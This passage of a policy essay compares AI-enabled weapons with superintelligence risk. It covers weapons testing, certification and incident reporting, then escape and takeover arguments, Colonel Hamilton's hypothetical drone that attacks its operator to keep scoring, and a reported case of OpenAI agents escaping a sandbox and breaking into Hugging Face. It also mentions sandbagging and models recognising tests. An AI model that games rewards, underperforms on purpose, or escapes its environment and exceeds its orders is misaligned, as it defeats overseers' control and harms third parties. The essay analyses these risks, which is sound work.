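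Excluding people as targets would protect medics and surrendering soldiers, whom software struggles to recognise. But an army under heavy jamming would lose a way to stop infantry. It could avoid part of that loss by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, as both sides in Ukraine do. The cable keeps a pilot in control and cannot be jammed, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag.

None of these limits restrains a deliberate attacker, who can draw the permitted area around a market.

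### Independent testing

To be 95% confident that a weapon errs less than once in 1,000 attacks, testers need about 3,000 realistic trials without an error. At 50 trials a day, that takes two months.

Two months of testing is short for a missile that will stay in service for 20 years, but long in Ukraine, where the enemy may change its camouflage or jamming within weeks. Testing every update in full would leave soldiers with software that no longer works. A sensible compromise is to release navigation fixes after a short check but require the full test before releasing any change to what the weapon may attack. Testers can run many of the trials in simulation if they compare a sample with real flights.

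Who runs the tests also matters. In 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half. The Senate's draft defence bill would create a command for robotic weapons with its own authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command may design more realistic trials than outsiders would, because it would know how it plans to use the drones. But a command created to field drones quickly has a reason to pass them, so an outside office should at least be able to see the raw results and delay a weapon that fails.

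### Crew certification

Airline pilots must qualify on each type of large aircraft before flying passengers in it, and must keep passing checks afterwards. Armies could likewise require operators to show that they can catch a weapon's mistakes in scenarios they have not seen before. This would address a problem Hawley found among Patriot crews, who practised set routines and learned to trust the software.

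Certification is expensive mainly because armies move people so often. If an operator needs *q* years to qualify and stays in the post for *T* years, the share of operators who are qualified at any time is

(*T* − *q*) ÷ *T*

When operators spend two years of a three-year posting in training, only a third of them are qualified at any time. Six-year postings would raise this to two-thirds without shortening the training. The Pentagon has a chance to make that change. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the services were due to receive directions on new careers in robotics by 4 December. The Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to start operating by October 2027.

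In a long war, an army that requires certified crews may have to leave some weapons unused for lack of qualified operators. It could let less experienced people use them in modes that require human approval and reserve the faster modes for qualified operators. That would slow the defence in a large missile attack, when speed matters most. Certification also does little to stop an operator who understands the weapon and wants to kill civilians with it.

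### Incident reporting

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The scheme collects reports of near misses as well as accidents, so airlines can learn about a problem such as a confusing cockpit display before it causes a fatal accident.

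Reporting could be even more useful for weapons, because thousands of drones may run the same program and a single report could lead to a fix for all of them. Much of this information is currently unavailable, including the full American reports on Patriot and Minab.

Armed forces have good reasons to keep incident reports secret. A published list of what fools a drone's camera would help an enemy evade it, and a report might lead commanders to ground a weapon during a battle. Armed forces could share reports on secure networks with allies who use the same equipment, and publish them once engineers have fixed the fault. The promise of leniency for those who report their own errors should cover honest mistakes but not recklessness. Otherwise, a commander who approved an unchecked target could escape blame by reporting himself.

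Reporting faults helps only if somebody acts on the reports. Before 2003, nobody acted on reports of Patriot's faulty identification equipment. Hegseth's memo on drone defences is a useful model because it assigns every obstacle to approval a responsible official, a deadline and a route to higher command. The Pentagon could do the same for every reported fault.

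## Comparison with superintelligence scenarios

Testing, crew certification and incident reporting rely on people surviving a failure and being able to correct its cause. Some researchers fear a failure that nobody could correct, in which a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, escapes human control and kills everyone or permanently takes power from people. No such system exists, so their case depends on argument and on experiments with much weaker systems, whereas AI-enabled weapons have already killed people.

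### The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building a superintelligence with methods like today's would almost certainly cause human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it throughout.

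Yudkowsky and Soares start from the claim that developers can build a superintelligent machine. Computer chips already switch far faster than brain cells, developers can copy a model thousands of times, and AI that helps with AI research could speed up progress further. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which machines will surpass people. They argue that much of what people can do comes from their tools and institutions, and that a machine would still have to learn many things through slow experiments in the real world.

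The book then argues that developers could not reliably give the machine the goals they intend. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, not by writing goals into its code, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will pursue in new conditions. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

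Critics answer that today's models mostly do what people ask, and that developers find and correct many faults in ordinary use. This is good evidence about current models, but weaker for a model that can recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues review some experiments in which models did worse than usual on ability tests when researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that almost any goal would give a superintelligence reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that control over resources could help with many goals, but deny that every capable AI must seek power. A program that plays one game of chess and then stops has no reason to acquire more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is more plausible for agents that pursue long tasks despite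 obstacles, which developers are trying to build.

The machine would also have to defeat the people trying to stop it. Yudkowsky has often compared this to chess against a far stronger player, in which a beginner cannot predict the moves but can predict the result. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that intelligence is different from power, and that people can limit a system's power by restricting its permissions. Defenders would also have AI. Sienicki and Sienicki add that even a global disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live in many places and can adapt. Anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail.

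Yudkowsky and Soares think people would get only one try at making a superintelligence safe, because nobody could correct one that had already escaped. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual deployment to produce smaller failures first, which companies and governments would learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from systems too weak to escape would apply to one strong enough to escape.

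Someone who gives each of these five claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance. At 50% each, the chance is about 3%. People who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore reach very different conclusions. This calculation leaves out other routes to disaster.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London that a drone had killed its operator in a simulation. The drone's task was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, but the operator had the final say over each attack. According to Asia Times, training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, and the operator's refusals kept it from doing so. After trainers taught it not to attack the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's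 orders.

The story spread around the world within days. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had held the conference, then posted a correction, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The War Zone, which had reported the story early, added the correction to its article.

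His story is therefore not evidence about any real drone, but the reasoning can be checked with assumed numbers. If a drone's software earns 10 points for each site it destroys, and the operator vetoes 3 of every 10 attacks, the software averages 7 points per site with the operator and 10 without. Removing the operator gains it 3 points per site, or 60 points over 20 sites.

The trainers now subtract 100 points for killing the operator. This penalty is large enough for a mission with 20 sites but not for one with 40, where killing the operator would gain 120 points. It also does not protect the radio mast, because destroying the mast blocks the vetoes equally well and carries no penalty.

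| Scoring rule, for 20 sites | Leave both alone | Kill the operator | Destroy the mast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for each site destroyed | 140 | 200 | 200 |
| The same, minus 100 for killing the operator | 140 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 points only for sites the operator approved | 140 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows assume human supervision, meaning the drone may strike unless its operator objects. If the drone needed the operator's approval to strike, it would score nothing after silencing the operator, under any rule.

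Rewarding a drone only for approved attacks removes its incentive to silence the operator but creates an incentive to mislead them. The drone could earn more points by choosing a camera angle that leaves out a church next to the target. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment that found a similar effect, in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems' answers more convincing to people but no more accurate.

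The drone behavior Hamilton described does not require superintelligence, although his statement, quoted by IEEE Spectrum, that the drone "started realizing" it would do better without its operator suggests deliberate scheming. A simple learning program could find the same strategy by trial and error if the simulation let it attack the mast and kept counting points afterwards. The trainers would see the destroyed mast in the results and could change the scoring before anyone built the drone.

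A superintelligence might work out the strategy of attacking the mast without trying it, recognise the simulation as a test, and wait to attack until it controlled real weapons. Both failures would start with a badly specified goal, but the simple program makes its mistake where people can observe and correct it.

The drones that have killed people in Ukraine probably could not fail in this way. According to available accounts, their software recognises objects and steers towards them, and there is no sign that it learns new strategies during a flight.

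### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents exceeded their orders, though they had no weapons. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards reduced. The company had tried to isolate the agents from the internet, but they got out, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that studied the attack, reported that about 700 agents took part.

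The agents were mainly looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. In their written reasoning, some agents noted that attacking another company was probably outside their instructions. One paused over this until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

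The attack did not improve their scores. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they continued because they were wrong about how OpenAI would grade it. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". Like Hamilton's imaginary drone, the agents caused harm while pursuing a score.

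This is the best evidence so far for the claim that developers cannot reliably control what capable agents pursue. It also gives some support to the claim about resources, because OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not yet operate alone long enough for a loss of control. Five months later, agents kept an unauthorised operation going for days by sharing the work.

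The incident is much weaker evidence that AI could defeat humanity. The agents got in one another's way, Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, and OpenAI stopped them. They were also taking a test that rewarded hacking, so they were more likely than agents doing ordinary office work to attack something. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. It commissioned an outside analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked the analysts to look only at the events of 7–13 July.

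OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious it was. The US Army had made a similar mistake with Patriot's identification equipment.

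*It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), by Rebecca Gordon, asks readers to imagine armed agents escaping in the same way, and says this is already happening in Ukraine. That misdescribes the Zaporizhzhia strike, because there is no sign that the drone escaped from the people who sent it. The escape and the strike belong in the same discussion because more capable agents could one day control weapons, but a rule that kept every agent within its instructions would not have protected the people in Zaporizhzhia.

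### How the risks differ

| | AI-enabled weapons | A superintelligence that escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Deaths, wreckage and official investigations | Argument, experiments and incidents with weaker systems |
| Mechanism | Poor engineering, inadequate training, careless deployment or misuse | A very capable system pursues unintended goals and resists correction |
| Scale | A few deaths to hundreds so far, and potentially millions if an error starts a war | Up to everyone |
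| Reversibility | Armies can repair or withdraw the weapon, though the deaths are permanent | Perhaps none |
| Warning | Test failures, near misses and earlier accidents | Perhaps smaller failures first, perhaps nothing |
| Remedy | Testing, training, limits on use and prosecution | Better methods of alignment and control, limits on access, or a halt to development |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover. By that measure, even the Minab strike was a local disaster. An accident that led to nuclear war could be catastrophic, but many people would probably survive. A permanent takeover by a superintelligence could be existential even if it killed nobody.

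The difference in reversibility affects how people can learn from failures. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Army could study what had gone wrong and change the system. The same approach would work for a superintelligence only if its early failures were small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones to be informative.

Testing is also less dependable for advanced models. A drone's image-recognition software cannot recognise a trial, so 3,000 realistic trials without an error are good evidence of how it will perform on its next flight in similar conditions. If a model can detect a test and change its behaviour, 3,000 clean results may show only how it behaves in tests. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models already identify some evaluations as tests. Researchers can make tests more realistic or examine the model's internal workings, but neither method is yet reliable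 enough to rule out hidden behaviour.

People who worry about superintelligence disagree sharply with their critics about remedies. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that stops the development of more powerful AI, enforced as a last resort by military action against illegal data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, with many separate defences that limit the damage from any one failure. They argue that restricting AI to a few organisations would create single points of failure.

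Halting development would sacrifice large benefits for little gain in safety if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, resilience would fail the one time it was critical. Governments can avoid such a stark choice with weapons because they can try a rule, count the accidents and revise the rule.

### An expected-loss calculation

One way to compare the risks is to multiply the number of deaths by their probability. Suppose accidents and misuse involving AI-enabled weapons kill 1,000 people a year for 30 years, or 30,000 people in all. A superintelligence that killed all 8 billion people would carry the same expected loss if its probability over that period were

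30,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000375

or about 1 in 267,000. Many published estimates are far higher. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median probability of about 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while generalist forecasters with good track records gave 0.38%. At 3%, the expected loss is 240 million deaths, 8,000 times the figure for weapons. Even at 0.38%, it is about 30 million.

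This argument depends on a probability that no one can measure. Engineers can estimate a drone's error rate from several thousand test flights, but there is no comparable set of trials for building a superintelligence. After months of discussion, the estimates of the specialists and the generalists in the tournament still differed by a factor of eight. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of this kind are too unreliable to guide policy. If a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss were enough to set priorities, anyone could justify a claim on a government's budget by describing a terrible enough disaster.

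Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction would be close to certain once someone built a superintelligence, so their argument does not depend on a tiny probability. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the five claims, and the multiplication cannot show who is right.

The figure for weapons also leaves out the risk that a weapons error starts a war. If the chance of an error starting a war that killed 50 million people were 1 in 1,000 over the same 30 years, this would add 50,000 expected deaths, more than all the ordinary accidents and misuse combined. That probability is nearly as hard to estimate as the one for superintelligence.

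Even correct totals would not show where effort does the most good. A training programme that prevented a tenth of the deaths from weapons would save 3,000 lives. Research on superintelligence would match this if it cut the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 2.7 million. An army could at least count how many errors its crews caught before and after the training, but nobody could tell whether the research had reduced the risk of extinction or increased it by speeding up AI development.

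People also disagree about how to weigh different harms, and the calculation leaves out two moral views. Some philosophers consider extinction far worse than 8 billion deaths, because it would prevent all future generations from existing. Others think a government has a special duty to the people its own weapons endanger now.

### A survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks on the same scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

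For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy or privacy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures.

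| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Misalignment was not among the top five. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the highest share for any risk.

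These results do not show that experts fear autonomous weapons more than superintelligence. The weapons category also covers malicious software and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, any of which could account for most of the concern. Superintelligence has no category of its own and is split between misalignment and dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception and AI systems that copy themselves. The five-year limit also excludes any superintelligence that arrives after 2030.

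A cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody counts as catastrophic on this scale, and so does human extinction. The scale is therefore unsuitable for comparing two risks that differ mainly in how bad the worst case could be. The differences between the percentages are also small. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which easily includes the figure for misalignment.

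Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not trained forecasters and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI. The study is more useful for its findings on safeguards. The experts thought practical measures would nearly halve the chance of catastrophe from both weapons and misalignment, although nobody asked them which measures would work.

### How autonomous weapons could make loss of control worse

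Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for losing control of an AI. It must have the necessary abilities, it must tend to use them against people's intentions, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Putting an AI in charge of weapons helps meet the third condition. A misaligned model that answers customers' questions has few ways to hurt anyone, but the same model in command of armed drones would already control weapons. Misalignment is therefore a reason for caution in addition to the unreliability that Anthropic cited in its dispute with the Pentagon.

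Autonomous weapons could also help a small group of people seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argue that leaders have always needed the cooperation of others and that AI could replace those others. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops the plot. The chance that none of them does so is

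0.99<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.004%

With 20 technicians in place of the soldiers, the figure is 82%. Real plotters choose loyal people, and soldiers influence one another, so the actual figures would differ. But the example shows how much protection a society can lose when weapons no longer need many people willing to operate them.

Today's drones offer less opportunity than this suggests because they still need launch crews. A drone without a radio link, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, is also very hard for an AI or anyone else to take over in flight, though someone could tamper with its software beforehand. Linking weapons to a central network lets a commander call off a mistaken attack, but also lets whoever controls the network misuse every weapon on it. An independent emergency stop that can only halt attacks would help with both problems.

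### Military competition

Grey and Segerie describe races between rivals as a risk amplifier, because the pressure to deploy first makes other dangers more likely. Suppose two countries are each developing a military AI system. A six-month test would cut the chance of a disastrous failure from 5% to 1%, but a country that tests while its rival does not would fall behind, which adds a 10% chance of losing a war.

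| | The rival tests | The rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Your country tests | 1% | About 11% |
| Your country skips the test | 5% | 5% |

The two countries are safest if both test. But if a government thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to skip the test, it does better on these numbers by skipping it too. Inspections or shared information could therefore make both sides more careful without either giving up its weapons. But if being six months ahead offered a large enough advantage, each side would skip the test even if it trusted the other to test.

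Some of this pressure is already visible in Trump's June 2026 order to adopt AI faster, which came a year after Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for optimism is weaker for AI-enabled weapons. They expect AI to spread slowly in dangerous fields because customers, regulators and courts punish unsafe products, but they exclude military AI from their analysis. Russian commanders who send an unproven drone into a Ukrainian city face no regulator, and the people it endangers are not their customers.

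### Whether a superintelligence would need these weapons

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence does not need existing drones. It could earn or steal money, hire or deceive people, and develop technologies that nobody has thought of. On their view, banning autonomous weapons would do little to protect people from a superintelligence, because it would have many other ways to harm them.

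This reply is strong if the machine is as capable as they imagine, but much weaker for less capable systems, which may arrive first. The Hugging Face agents relied on existing weaknesses in other people's computers, and a misaligned system of moderate ability might likewise rely on existing weapons. The reply also does not apply to a small group of people who want to seize power, since they would have no superhuman inventions to use instead. Limits on autonomous weapons are therefore worth having for these cases, but they do not remove the need to control the most capable models.

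### Whether one worry distracts from the other

Critics of the superintelligence debate often say it draws attention away from harm happening now. *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that talk of AI destroying humanity suits technology companies and hinders the regulation of present harms. Hamilton's story gives this complaint some support. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* describes a media frenzy over a drone that never existed, and few people who read that coverage will have heard of the Patriot shootdowns, which killed people.

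The opposite complaint is that wars and scandals always seem more urgent than a danger that has not yet arrived. On this view, a government that acts only after people have died will deal with weapons accidents but neglect superintelligence, and will have no time to prepare if that danger is real.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the first complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. This is good evidence about public opinion, but weaker evidence about ministers and research funders, who lack the time and money to address everything.

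Some campaigners work on both dangers. The Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots* in 2017 and organised a public call for a ban on developing superintelligence in 2025. Much of the practical work also overlaps, because independent testers, secure networks, working stop commands and honest incident reports would help with either danger. The two compete more seriously for people's time where the work differs. A diplomat who spends two years negotiating limits on drones cannot spend those years negotiating limits on data centres, and an engineer who studies how models deceive their testers is not improving a drone's ability to identify objects correctly.
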